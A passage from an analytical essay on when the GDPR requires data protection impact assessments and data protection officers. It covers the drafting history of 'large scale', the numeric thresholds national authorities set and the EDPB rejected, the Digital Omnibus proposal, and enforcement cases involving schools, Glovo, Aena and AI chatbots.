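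The WP248 guidelines are not binding law, but they have great influence. After reviewing the EDPB's first opinions on national lists, the lawyer Kuan Hon concluded in SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* (2018) that "WP248 is king".

### Consulting the authority before processing starts

Under Article 36, the controller must consult the authority before processing starts if its assessment shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this would require consultation after nearly every mandatory assessment, because high risk before safeguards is what makes an assessment mandatory. The Working Party reads it more narrowly and asks for consultation only when the residual risk, which remains after the planned safeguards, is high.

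The controller sends the authority its assessment and describes the purposes of the processing and the safeguards. If the authority believes the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can use any of its other powers, including a ban. It can extend the deadline to 14 weeks for a complex case and pause it while waiting for information. A controller that rates its residual risk as moderate avoids this delay, which gives controllers a reason to be optimistic about their own safeguards.

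The Commission's original proposal would have obliged the authority to prohibit processing that did not comply, whereas the final text requires the authority to give advice and lets it decide whether to impose a ban.

### How the drafters considered numbers and left them out

The drafters considered numerical thresholds. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) is a working document that sets the three institutions' drafts side by side. The drafts differed widely on the duty to appoint a data protection officer.

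| Draft | Who would have had to appoint an officer |
|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | Public bodies, enterprises with 250 or more employees, and organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring |
| Parliament, March 2014 | As above, but with more than 5,000 people's data in any 12 months in place of 250 employees; also organisations whose core activities involve certain sensitive data |
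| Council, June 2015 | Only those that EU or national law required to have one |
| Final text, 2016 | Public bodies, and organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring or large-scale processing of special categories or criminal records |

The Commission's proposed threshold of 250 employees was a poor proxy for risk to the people in a company's databases. A ten-person company can run an app with millions of users, while a builder with 300 employees may hold little beyond staff records and invoices. The Commission's separate rule on monitoring partly covered the small company, but the builder would still have needed a data protection officer.

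Parliament's proposed threshold of 5,000 people reflected the scale of processing better than the 250-employee threshold did. It also triggered more obligations, because the same figure appeared on a list of processing "likely to present specific risks". A controller above it would have needed an impact assessment as well as a data protection officer, and a representative in the EU if it was based elsewhere. However, the threshold was low. A shop that signs up 14 customers a day for its loyalty card would exceed it within a year. So would an online magazine with 5,001 subscribers, which needs no assessment under the Working Party's guidelines. Other proposals went lower still. Jutta Steinruck, a member of Parliament, wanted to replace the 250-employee threshold with one based on processing the personal data of more than 20 people, according to Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Jutta STEINRUCK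 related to 2012/2011(COD)*.

Parliament adopted the 5,000 figure on 12 March 2014 in a package of 207 amendments. In the previous day's debate, Timothy Kirkhope warned against placing the same burden on small firms as on multinationals that handle massive amounts of data, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). National governments, meeting in the Council, were also worried about costs and wanted to reduce them by "sharpening the risk-based approach", as another Council note put it. A paper by the Council's Presidency, the country chairing the talks, went further, with only a "very high level of risk" triggering an impact assessment (Council of the European Union, 2014).

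The final text includes neither number. Instead, its rules on data protection officers use the phrase "large scale", which had been in the Commission's draft rules on impact assessments since 2012 without a definition. This narrowed the rule on monitoring, which had no condition about scale in the Commission's version. It also exempted the builder and the loyalty-card shop, but they now have to work out for themselves that they are exempt.

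### Three cases

The nine criteria are easier to judge when applied to three hypothetical cases: a village doctor who works alone and has 1,800 patients, a school that tests face recognition for a few weeks to record attendance in one class of 25, and a general-purpose chatbot that has ten million users in the EU and stores their conversations.

| Criterion | Village doctor | School pilot | Chatbot |
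|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | No | No | If it builds profiles of users |
| 2. Automated decisions | No | No | No |
| 3. Systematic monitoring | No | Yes | Arguable |
| 4. Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 5. Large scale | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Combined datasets | No | No | If it reuses chats for training |
| 7. Vulnerable people | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| 8. Innovative technology | No | Yes | Probably |
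| 9. Blocks a right or service | No | No | No |
| Assessment necessary? | No | Yes | Yes |

The doctor meets two criteria but is exempt because Recital 91 covers patients' data processed by an "individual" doctor. If she takes on three partners and the practice grows to 7,000 patients, one careful assessor could argue that it is still a local surgery, far smaller than a hospital, and needs no assessment. Another could argue that the exemption no longer applies and that an assessment is necessary because the practice already meets two criteria without counting scale. They could also disagree if she continues to practise alone but starts using AI software to write up consultations, which adds the criterion of innovative technology. The recital exempts her work with patients' data in general terms, but its drafters probably did not have such software in mind.

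A test based only on scale would miss the school pilot. None of the three automatic cases in Article 35(3) applies, because 25 pupils are not a large scale and a classroom is not open to the public. Parliament's threshold of 5,000 people would not have covered it either. Yet the pilot meets four criteria, and two assessors would have to disagree about three of them to reach different answers. One might say, for example, that face recognition is no longer innovative. National authorities have also disagreed about the technology. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, seven of 22 authorities treated biometric identification as enough on its own to require an assessment in their draft lists. The harder question for the school is whether to consult the authority, which depends on the residual risk. An assessor would find little if they thought that letting pupils opt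 out solved the problem, but a lot if they doubted that children can refuse their teacher.

Large scale is the only criterion the chatbot clearly meets, and an assessor could count anywhere from one to seven. A low count is hard to defend, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the guidelines treat private communications as highly personal. The practical disagreement is about whether the automatic case for large-scale processing of special categories of data applies. The company could argue that it doesn't because the chatbot does not ask for health data, but if only 1% of users mention a medical condition, the company holds health data on 100,000 people. If the automatic case applies, the company must make an assessment. Otherwise it faces only the two-criteria presumption, which it can try to rebut with written reasons.

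The chatbot company is less clearly required to appoint a data protection officer than to carry out an impact assessment. Storing conversations is probably one of its core activities, for the same reason that keeping records is one for a hospital. Whether that storage amounts to "regular and systematic monitoring", or to large-scale processing of special categories, is debatable. The school needs an officer if it is a public body, however small the pilot. If the company builds its chatbot on another developer's model, it must still carry out its own assessment, but it can draw on the developer's.

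Careful assessors disagree most about services that are small and new. Suppose a chatbot has 3,000 users and only helps them write job applications. One assessor counts it as innovative technology that processes highly personal data, since a CV reveals a person's whole career, and concludes that a data protection impact assessment is necessary. Another considers chatbots commonplace and CVs much less intimate than medical records, and finds that none of the criteria for high-risk processing apply. If the service grows to ten million users, the controller must reconsider the question, because the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes.

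### The controller applies the test to itself

The controller initially decides for itself whether its processing is large-scale, how many criteria the processing meets and how much risk remains after safeguards. The Working Party expects controllers to assess their risks continuously to notice when processing becomes high-risk. This is somewhat circular, since controllers need a rough risk assessment to find out whether they need a formal one.

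Self-assessment has advantages, because controllers know their own systems best and no authority could classify every database in Europe. Having to sign a written explanation may also make managers think harder about their decisions. The Working Party advises controllers to carry out an impact assessment when they are unsure whether they need one. It also advises organisations to record how they decided whether to appoint a data protection officer, unless they obviously do not need one.

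This arrangement is weak because the controller decides whether an assessment is needed and must carry it out if it is. Even an honest controller may resolve doubtful criteria in its own favour and count one as met instead of three. The data protection officer is best placed to object, and the officer's views should be recorded. But a private company must have an officer only if it carries out certain kinds of processing on a large scale, which it also judges for itself. A company that wrongly decides its processing is not large-scale can therefore end up with neither an assessment nor an officer to question the decision.

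An outsider would find such a mistake hard to spot. Controllers do not have to publish their assessments, and they must send them to the authority only if it asks or if they have to consult it. They do not have to report a decision that no assessment was necessary. Bommasani and colleagues' warning about "null compliance" applies here too, because outsiders cannot tell a controller that correctly concluded it was exempt from one that never considered the question.

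## National numbers for large scale and why the European board rejected them

Around the time the GDPR began to apply in 2018, several national authorities set their own numbers for "large scale". *GDPR’s Most Frequently Asked Questions*, a client guide from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, quotes a LinkedIn complaint by Viljar Peep, who headed the Estonian authority, that the "European guidelines on DPOs and impact assessments are not helpful". He thought organisations needed a clear cutoff to know whether the duties applied to them.

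### What the authorities published

Breitbarth collected the figures of four authorities in *On large-scale data processing and GDPR compliance*. The last column of the table compares the general figures with national populations of about 1.3 million, 10.6 million and 83 million.

| Country | Processing is large-scale if it covers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 5,000 people, for special categories of data and criminal records | 0.4% |
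| Estonia | 10,000 people, for other data with an elevated risk | 0.8% |
| Estonia | 50,000 people, for all other data | 3.8% |
| Czech Republic | 10,000 people, or if more than 20 branches or 20 employees process the data | 0.1% |
| Germany | More than 5 million people, or at least 40% of the relevant population | 6% |
| Netherlands | More than 10,000 patients, for small medical practices | Not a general figure |

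Breitbarth puts the Czech figure of 10,000 people at 0.01% of the population, but it is about 0.1% of 10.6 million. With that corrected, Estonia's general figure is still about 40 times the Czech one as a share of population, and Germany's is about 64 times. A database of Estonians alone could never reach Germany's figure of 5 million, since there are only 1.3 million Estonians, but it could meet the 40% alternative.

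A threshold may not need to grow with the population. If a company loses 10,000 people's medical records, the harm to each person is the same in the Czech Republic as in Germany. A threshold set as a share of the population makes more sense when the danger is to society as a whole, for instance if one company holds profiles of most of a country's voters. The Working Party's first factor allows either a fixed number or a share.

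Only Estonia varied its figure with the sensitivity of the data. Its middle tier covers banking and payment data, e-signatures, private communications, real-time location and profiling with legal consequences. In effect, the authority counts one health record as ten ordinary records and one bank record as five. These weights are rough, but the Working Party gave its four factors none. Breitbarth adds that any database of more than 50,000 people would trigger an impact assessment in Estonia, which goes further than the Working Party's guidelines. Scale is only one of the nine criteria in those guidelines, and processing usually has to meet two to require an assessment.

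The Dutch authority wrote its rule for health care. Under it, hospitals, pharmacies, care groups and general practice centres always process data on a large scale. Smaller general practices, pharmacists who work alone and specialist clinics do so only if they have more than 10,000 patients and keep all the files in one system.

These rules give different answers for the village doctor who takes on three partners and ends up with 7,000 patients. Her practice would be large-scale in Estonia, where the threshold for health data is 5,000 people. It would fall below the Dutch threshold, and below the Czech one too unless more than 20 of its staff handled the records. In Germany it would be far below the 5 million threshold, but it could still qualify if it treated more than 40% of the village and the village were the relevant population. Like the Working Party's factor, the German percentage doesn't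 specify which population to use.

The Polish and British authorities explained "large scale" without giving a number. The Polish authority gave examples, including medical records, employee files and databases that track what people browse, buy and watch.

### National lists and the consistency procedure

The Czech, Estonian and Greek numbers reached the EDPB because the national authorities had put them in their lists of high-risk processing. Article 35(4) of the GDPR requires every authority to publish a list of the types of processing that need an impact assessment. Article 35(5) allows an authority to publish a list of the types that do not need one.

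Neither list can be complete. The general test in Article 35(1) always prevails, so processing missing from the first list may still need an assessment. The IAPP reports that the controller has to make what the EDPB calls an "ad hoc decision" if the processing is on neither list and is not one of the regulation's three automatic cases.

An authority cannot adopt a list on its own if the list affects other countries. Article 35(6) applies a consistency procedure to lists that cover offering goods or services to people in several member states, monitoring their behaviour there, or processing that may substantially affect the free movement of data within the EU. The procedure has four steps:

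1. The authority sends its draft to the EDPB.
2. The EDPB adopts an opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or 14 if the matter is complex.
3. The authority must take "utmost account" of the opinion and reply within two weeks whether it will amend its draft.
4. If the authority refuses, the EDPB resolves the dispute with a binding decision.

The procedure does not cover purely local processing. Authorities also do not have to submit their guidance on when to appoint a data protection officer, even though the duty to appoint one also depends on the phrase "large scale".

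### The EDPB's opinions of 2018

Twenty-two authorities submitted drafts in the first round, covering about 260 types of processing. The EDPB wanted every authority to treat a core of these types alike, and left the rest to national discretion rather than trying to merge the drafts into a single European list. The EDPB's *Opinion 7/2018* (2018), on the Greek draft, gives the aim as avoiding "significant inconsistencies that may affect the equivalent protection of the data subjects".

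To build this core, the board asked some authorities to add entries and others to remove or narrow them. Estonia, for example, had to add biometric identification and genetic data, each in combination with at least one other criterion. The Czech authority had to drop international data transfers. It also had to stop treating the first use of a technology in the country as high-risk, because a first use is not necessarily dangerous.

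The EDPB asked the Czech, Estonian and Greek authorities to delete their numbers. It told the Greek authority that the GDPR does not define "large scale" precisely, that the Working Party recommended several factors, and that "those factors are sufficient to assess" whether processing is large-scale. The Board gave the same reason in its opinions on the Czech draft (*Stanovisko č. 4/2018*, 2018, in Czech) and the Estonian draft (*Opinia 6/2018*, 2018, in Polish). It did not say that any of the figures was too high or too low, or discuss whether an authority could use a number alongside the factors.

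The Board's general aim supports a better argument. An online shop with 30,000 ordinary customers would have been large-scale under the Czech number but not under the Estonian one, although its customers faced the same risk in both countries. But this is an argument only against countries using different numbers, and a single number for the whole EU would also have solved the problem. The Board did not propose one. Doing so would have been awkward then, because the Board was commenting on national drafts and the Working Party had already concluded that no single number could suit every situation.

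According to SCL, the EDPB made no such request to Germany or the Netherlands. The Dutch number was in guidance for the health sector, so the EDPB may never have had to consider it.

In its Estonian and Czech opinions, the EDPB left the entry on monitoring employees in place and only recommended that the authorities refer to the two criteria behind it, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people. SCL's list of 17 authorities whose entries on this the EDPB "disagreed with" can therefore make the opinions seem stronger than they are.

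The EDPB later accepted a numerical threshold in a different setting, when it reviewed lists of exempt processing from the Czech Republic, France and Spain in 2019. The French authority wanted to exempt human resources processing by employers with fewer than 250 staff, the same figure the Commission had once proposed for data protection officers. According to the IAPP, the Board approved this because the exemption covered only processing that the law requires and that is not large-scale. A French employer with 200 staff must therefore still judge for itself whether its processing is large-scale.

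The Board also objected to vague language in national drafts. Liechtenstein's draft list referred to "extensive" processing of biometric data, which the Board found "not clear enough". If Liechtenstein meant large-scale processing, the Board wanted the list to say so. This change made the wording consistent with other countries' lists, but companies still had no figure for how much biometric data counted as large scale.

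### What Greece and Estonia did next

The Greek authority received the opinion on 2 October 2018 and discussed it a week later. Its *Decision 65/2018* (Hellenic Data Protection Authority, 2018) records a unanimous vote to accept the Board's requests. The authority replaced its "quantitative criteria" with the four factors.

Estonia complied on paper with its *List of cross-border processing operations*, which states that large scale "shall not be defined by exact minimum number of data subjects" when processing crosses borders, and then repeats the four factors. The regulation has three automatic cases, and the list adds ten types of processing, such as processing that might expose people to identity theft or reveal their finances. All ten apply only if the processing is on a large scale, a term the authority may no longer define by number for cross-border processing.

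However, the authority still gives out its numbers. In May 2025 the organisation DNAlyse asked about its responsibilities under the GDPR, and the authority replied in June with advice on when a data protection officer is necessary. The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate's *Answer to request* (2025) explains that the regulation does not define large scale, then lists the four factors and gives the authority's own guideline, with the same figures of 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 people that Peep had published seven years earlier.

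This does not openly defy the EDPB, because the letter is about data protection officers and the Board's opinion was about a list of processing that needs an impact assessment. After the opinions, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner wondered whether the three countries would keep applying their numbers to processing within their own borders. The Estonian authority's general guideline does not mention borders, so a small company with foreign customers could easily rely on it for the wrong purpose. The Czech authority may also have kept some numbers, since the law firm activeMind.legal reports that it "specified several levels" for large-scale data in its published list.

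### How far the national lists agree

The EDPB reviewed nine more national lists after the first 22. The 31 lists came from all 27 EU countries, the UK, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Only Denmark's, in the second group, drew no recommendations. The EDPB was still reviewing national lists in April 2024, when it adopted an opinion on a Latvian list of exempt processing.

*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, by Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues, compares lists of activities that need an impact assessment from the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It reports 94 distinct activities across the lists. The working version also gives the total as 100, and its table has 106 rows.

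Ten of these activities apply everywhere because they come from the regulation. Biometric data, genetic data, and communication or location data each appear on more than 20 national lists, which is roughly the common core that the EDPB wanted. Only 16 of the 106 activities apply in at least half of the countries, and 43 apply in just one. Poland has the most activities, with 31, so it added 21 to the regulation's ten. France and Greece have 30 each, while Malta and Sweden have 15 each, having added five.

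Some of this divergence is only a matter of wording. Six of the 43 single entries come from Estonia's list, and most of those six describe risks that other countries cover under broader headings such as financial data. Five more are variations on processing location data. The table also has separate rows for assessing creditworthiness and solvency. A researcher who merged such entries would find fewer activities and more agreement.

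National lists can also set different rules under the same heading. According to Rintamäki and colleagues, the lists of Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece include the use of AI. But the Greek list treats AI as one kind of innovative technology, and requires an assessment only when such technology is combined with certain purposes or types of data. A Greek company that uses AI to predict which machines in its factory will break down would probably not need an assessment, even if the system stores the operators' names.

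Because no list is exhaustive, a Swedish company may need an assessment for something that only the Polish list mentions, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that more companies have to write assessments. Rintamäki and colleagues are more concerned about short lists, because they give controllers less guidance. The differences are most burdensome for companies that operate in many countries and have to check each list, often in translation, before they can conclude that they are exempt.

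### The proposal for one European list

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would have to prepare a list of processing that needs an impact assessment, a list of processing that does not, a common template, and a method for assessments. The Commission would then review and adopt them.

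The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). Lexgo reports that they welcomed harmonised rules on impact assessments but wanted the EDPB to control them. The disagreement is about who should decide how far the duty reaches. The Commission also has economic goals, and by adopting the list of exempt processing it could relieve whole industries of the duty without amending the GDPR. With the EDPB in control, the data protection authorities would write the rules they later enforce.

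The Omnibus was still a proposal in December 2026. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Next, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission will negotiate the final text in a trilogue, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Controllers must keep using the national lists until the institutions agree and the new lists are ready.

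A single list would spare companies from comparing 30 national lists, but it would not necessarily make "large scale" any clearer. The Board, which would write the list, decided in 2018 that the four factors were sufficient, and if it borrows entries from the national lists, many of those entries will still use the phrase. The common template would help even less, because a company needs it only after concluding that it must carry out an assessment.

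### Certainty for small firms against arbitrary lines

A numerical threshold is most useful to a small organisation. A physiotherapy clinic can look up its number of patients in a minute, and an authority can check it just as quickly. Weighing four factors against each other may require a lawyer, and even a lawyer can't give a definite answer.

Breitbarth takes a different view, arguing that formal guidance limits companies' freedom to interpret the law for themselves. That freedom may let them keep doing business as before, as long as they can document a convincing explanation. The freedom helps companies with a legal department, but a small firm is more likely to pay for advice it can barely afford or to ignore the question.

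Mistakes close to a numerical threshold do little damage, although the usual objection is that any number is arbitrary, since nothing changes when a clinic registers its 5,000th patient. A clinic with 5,100 patients may write an assessment it didn't need, and one with 4,900 may skip an assessment but must still keep its records secure. Mistakes far from the threshold are more serious. A company that stores the genomes of 3,000 people for decades would be below every national number in the table, unless those people made up 40% of whatever population is relevant in Germany. Under the four factors, its processing could well be large-scale because of the volume of data and how long the company keeps it.

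A number for "large scale" does limited harm in the rules on impact assessments, because the genome company would still need an assessment if it met two other criteria, such as sensitive data and innovative technology. It also provides limited certainty, because a firm below the number still has to check the other criteria. A number would have more effect on the duty to appoint a data protection officer, which for private organisations depends on large scale. It would settle the question for most small firms, but would also exempt the genome company completely.

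Estonia's current practice is a reasonable compromise. The authority presents the factors first and the numbers second, which in effect makes the numbers a presumption. Most organisations can settle the question by counting, and the authority can still argue that an unusual case, such as the genome company, is large-scale. The drawback is that a firm below the number cannot be certain it is exempt.

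An EU-wide presumption of this kind would need a figure that 27 countries could accept, and the national numbers are little help in choosing one. Germany's general threshold is 500 times the Czech one. Germany's larger population explains a factor of about eight, and the remaining factor of more than 60 suggests that the authorities had no shared evidence about the scale at which processing becomes dangerous.

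## How the definitions held up when authorities enforced them

Since 2019, national authorities have fined organisations for skipping an impact assessment, for writing a poor one and for failing to appoint a data protection officer. The decisions show how the authorities interpreted "high risk" and "large scale" when a penalty depended on those terms. They also show how authorities detect breaches of duties that leave little trace outside an organisation's own files. Few of the cases were borderline. More often, the parties disputed the quality of an assessment, or the organisation had not understood that it needed one.

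### Small groups at high risk

The hypothetical school that tests face recognition on one class resembles a real one in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, which tried out the technology for a limited period to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The Swedish data protection authority, now called IMY, learnt of the trial from press reports and fined the municipality SEK 200,000 (about €20,000). The maximum fine it can impose on a public body is SEK 10 million, according to its notice, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (IMY, 2019).

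According to the IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the school board carried out a risk assessment of sorts before the trial. The assessment relied on the system's security and the pupils' consent, among other things, and concluded that there was no high risk. The authority disagreed, holding that the consent was invalid because pupils are in a much weaker position than their school, that the assessment was inadequate, and that the school board should have consulted the authority before starting. The school board's mistake about consent therefore also distorted its judgment of the risk.

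The authority based its decision on the sensitivity of the data and the pupils' dependence on the school. As in the hypothetical case, scale did not determine the outcome. The freedom to weigh such factors made the decision harder to predict. Sofia Edvardsen, a lawyer who thought the authority was right, told Computer Weekly that she "had not expected such a strict interpretation" (*Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone*). The school board appealed.

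The case is less useful for judging how large a fine a missing assessment brings, because the fine also covered the unlawful use of biometric data. A later Swedish fine is easier to interpret. In November 2023 IMY fined the education board of Östersund SEK 300,000 for using Google Workspace without an impact assessment, according to DataGuidance's notice *Sweden*. Twenty-four schools were using the software, yet the fine was only 50% larger than the one involving a single class.

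Two Finnish decisions from May 2020 also involved fairly ordinary organisations. One concerned Kymen Vesi, a water company that tracked its vehicles and used the location data to monitor employees' working hours, among other things. After a complaint, the authority found that the company had made no impact assessment and fined it €16,000 (EDPB, *Finnish DPA imposed three administrative fines for data protection violations*, 2020). The notice mentions vulnerable individuals and systematic monitoring as reasons why location data can require an assessment. Both are among the Working Party's nine criteria, and neither depends on how many employees a company has.

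The authority penalised Kymen Vesi for failing to follow the required procedure for location tracking, without finding that any employee had suffered harm. This is about as close as enforcement comes to a purely ex ante duty. The tracking itself was lawful, according to the law firm Krogerus (2020). The company explained that it had begun the tracking before the rules came into force and had not understood them correctly, but Krogerus reports that the authority's sanctions board considered this irrelevant. A clearer definition might not have helped, because the authority had already published a decision on when location data needs an assessment.

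The second Finnish case began with an anonymous tip about the taxi company Taksi Helsinki, according to the law firm Borenius (2020). In the summer of 2019 the company had installed cameras in its cars that recorded video and sound. Investigators found that it had done no impact assessment for the cameras, for its use of location data, or for the automated decisions and profiling in its loyalty scheme. The authority fined it €72,000 and ordered it to carry out the missing assessments (EDPB, *Finnish DPA imposes administrative fine for several deficiencies in personal data processing*, 2020).

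Passengers could see Taksi Helsinki's cameras but had no way of knowing about the profiling, because the company's privacy statement did not mention it. Outsiders can draw attention to what they can see a company doing, but the authority must then look for the rest. If the company had profiled its customers without installing cameras, the authority might never have had a reason to investigate.

### How authorities found that processing was large-scale

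Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, decided in 2020 that the delivery company Glovo should have appointed a data protection officer. Two people had complained, in May and November 2019, that Glovo had no officer they could send their complaints to. Glovo replied that neither the GDPR nor Spanish law required it to have one. It added that a data protection committee it had set up in June 2018 already did the officer's work.

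The AEPD fined Glovo €25,000. Its decision, the *Resolución de procedimiento sancionador*, addresses whether the duty applied in a single sentence, which states that Glovo processes personal data on a large scale. The decision does not give the number of customers or apply the Working Party's four factors. It also does not discuss whether Glovo's core activities require "regular and systematic monitoring" of people, which is a separate condition in the provision it cites.

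The authority mentions the number of customers only when it explains the size of the fine, where it treats the number as an aggravating circumstance. The same fact therefore both brought Glovo within the duty to appoint a data protection officer and increased the penalty for breaching it. The result is easy to defend, since an app that delivers to customers in many cities handles a great deal of data about where they live and what they buy. But the authority never gives a figure, so a regional delivery firm with 8,000 customers could not tell from the decision whether it needs an officer.

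Glovo's account also changed. In March 2020 it told the AEPD that it had formally appointed an officer on 23 May 2019, two days after the first complaint. Spanish law allows ten days to report an appointment, but Glovo reported this one on 31 January 2020, shortly after the AEPD opened proceedings. The complainants therefore got what they wanted months before the AEPD fined Glovo.

A dispute about high risk arose in France in 2022, when the CNIL, the French authority, fined the chat service Discord €800,000 for several breaches. Discord had considered an impact assessment unnecessary, but the CNIL disagreed because of the volume of data and because minors used the service. These reasons roughly match two of the nine criteria. Discord carried out two assessments during the proceedings, and both concluded that a high risk was unlikely.

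The CNIL could be right even if Discord's conclusions were too, because the duty to assess depends on what a controller can reasonably expect beforehand, and the point of an assessment is to find out more. However, Discord also had an obvious interest in reaching a reassuring conclusion, since it was writing during a case about whether it had broken the law.

Small organisations can pay very little for breaking the same rules. DSGVO-Portal's list of fines includes one of €1,999, imposed on Shopbag Group Online in March 2025 for not appointing a data protection officer. An outside adviser would probably cost more than that within a year or two. A fine of this size deters only a company that expects the authority to order it to appoint an officer anyway, or that worries about its reputation.

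### Disputes about the quality of an assessment

Spain's largest GDPR fine so far was for breaching the rules on impact assessments. In November 2025 the data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 over a programme that let passengers board by face recognition. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), lists the fine under Article 35 alone. The fine exceeds the fixed maximum of €10 million for this kind of breach, so the authority must have relied on the alternative maximum of 2% of annual turnover.

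Pilots began in 2019, first at Menorca, Barcelona and Madrid airports, and registered more than 62,000 users, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. Fundación Éticas, a Barcelona non-profit, complained to the authority together with an anonymous individual. Aena suspended the programme in June 2024, well before the decision.

The AEPD objected mainly that Aena had not shown it needed biometric data. QR codes or digital boarding passes could also speed up boarding, less intrusively. Aena kept the face templates in a central database and compared each passenger with everyone in it, which gave passengers less control over their data and made a leak more damaging. In the authority's view, the potential harm from such a leak appeared to outweigh the expected benefit.

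Aena (2025) called the duty a formal one and said that it would challenge the fine in court. It argued that it had written impact assessments before the pilots and that the authority was wrong to find them inadequate. It also pointed out that passengers had volunteered and that no data had leaked. It never claimed that the processing was too small or too safe to need an assessment. The court case is therefore unlikely to clarify what "high risk" or "large scale" means, even if Aena wins.

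The AEPD treated the duty as more than the formality Aena described. An authority that reviews an assessment can also review the company's judgment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The AEPD in effect concluded that Aena had not justified its system, and it imposed the fine and temporarily suspended the processing. It was therefore able to use a paperwork duty to stop a product before it caused any documented damage. Supporters of early duties would count this as a success, but a company could reasonably object that it could not have known in advance how strong its justification had to be.

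The AEPD brought two similar cases in football. In December 2024 it fined LaLiga, the Spanish football league, €1 million over biometric access controls at stadiums. Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics* reports that the league contests the decision. A year later the AEPD fined FC Barcelona €500,000. The club had used face and voice recognition to update its membership records, and the AEPD found the club's impact assessment inadequate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona DPIA required for processing biometric data*.

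All three Spanish cases involve biometric data, which more than 20 national lists name as a reason for an assessment. The AEPD therefore imposed its best-known fines for poor or missing assessments where the definition of high risk was already clearest. None of these decisions concerns a case like the practice with four doctors or the company that stores 3,000 genomes, so they have barely narrowed the "large grey zone" that the Working Party described.

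The number of people affected also seems to have had little influence on the size of the fines, so an organisation could not have predicted its fine from that number. Aena's fine was about €160 per registered user, while the Skellefteå fine was about €900 per pupil. The two are not strictly comparable, because Swedish public bodies face a much lower maximum fine and the school had committed other breaches.

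### The cases on AI chatbots

The British case on Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, was entirely about the impact assessment. Snap released the chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to its other users two months later. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, to which Snap could respond. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before the launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17.

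Snap had written assessments before the ICO intervened, so this was another dispute about quality. Snap then produced a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation without a fine, satisfied that Snap now complied. The regulator obtained a better assessment without having to prove that My AI had harmed any child, but only about 15 months after the first release, and My AI remained available throughout. The new assessment could still lead to better safeguards, but it came too late to affect the decision to launch.

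The Italian authority, the Garante, relied more on the GDPR's general rules. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, shortly after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it in late April, after giving users more information and adding age checks. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent, had not reported the data breach to the Garante and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision is weak evidence of how courts read the law.

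The Garante acted earlier on Replika, a chatbot that its maker, Luka, offers as a virtual companion. In February 2023, after press reports and the regulator's own tests pointed to risks for children, it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It fined the company €5 million in 2025, again over the legal basis, transparency and age checks. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its annual survey of GDPR fines lists Luka with TikTok and Google as examples of enforcement against digital platforms.

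The Garante did not announce either fine as a penalty for a missing impact assessment. It relied on rules that bind every controller, whatever its size, so it did not need to show that a chatbot was large-scale. This limits the damage a vague trigger can do in data protection, because a controller that wrongly considers itself exempt from an assessment must still obey the rest of the law. SB 53 has no such fallback for developers below its compute threshold, so a mistake in the threshold matters more.

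### Why nobody can simply count the fines

The largest public source of data on GDPR fines is the Enforcement Tracker, maintained by the law firm CMS. By March 2026 it held 3,062 cases, and fines in the 2,685 cases with complete details totalled about €6.11 billion. According to CMS, the most frequent reasons for significant fines are a missing legal basis and breaches of the general principles, and poor security is another major reason. CMS says authorities are paying more attention to impact assessments, but its summary does not give the number or share of fines that cite Article 35 or Article 37.

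The figure can't be worked out from the tracker's categories either, because the tracker assigns each case to a type of violation, and cases about impact assessments fall under several types.

| Case | Articles cited | Type of violation in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Aena | 35 | General data processing principles |
| LaLiga | 35 | Information security measures |
| Kymen Vesi | 35 | General data processing principles |
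| Taksi Helsinki | 5, 6 and 35 | General data processing principles |
| Skellefteå | 5, 9, 35 and 36 | Legal basis |
| Glovo | 37 | Involvement of the data protection officer |

Searching the GDPR Enforcement Tracker by type of violation finds fines for missing data protection officers, but fines for missing impact assessments are mixed in with the most common types. Searching by article works better but can also mislead. The tracker's entry on *Kymen Vesi Oy* cites only Article 35, whereas Krogerus reports that the fine also covered the rules on building privacy into a system's design and default settings. The entry on Aena states that the company failed to carry out an assessment beforehand, but the dispute is about whether its assessments were good enough.

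In at least three of these six cases, a breach of Article 35 or 37 supported a fine without any other breach. We cannot estimate from them how often this happens, because they are among the best-known decisions and not a random sample. A proper count would require reading every decision that cites either article, in more than twenty languages.

### Whether enforcement waits for something to go wrong

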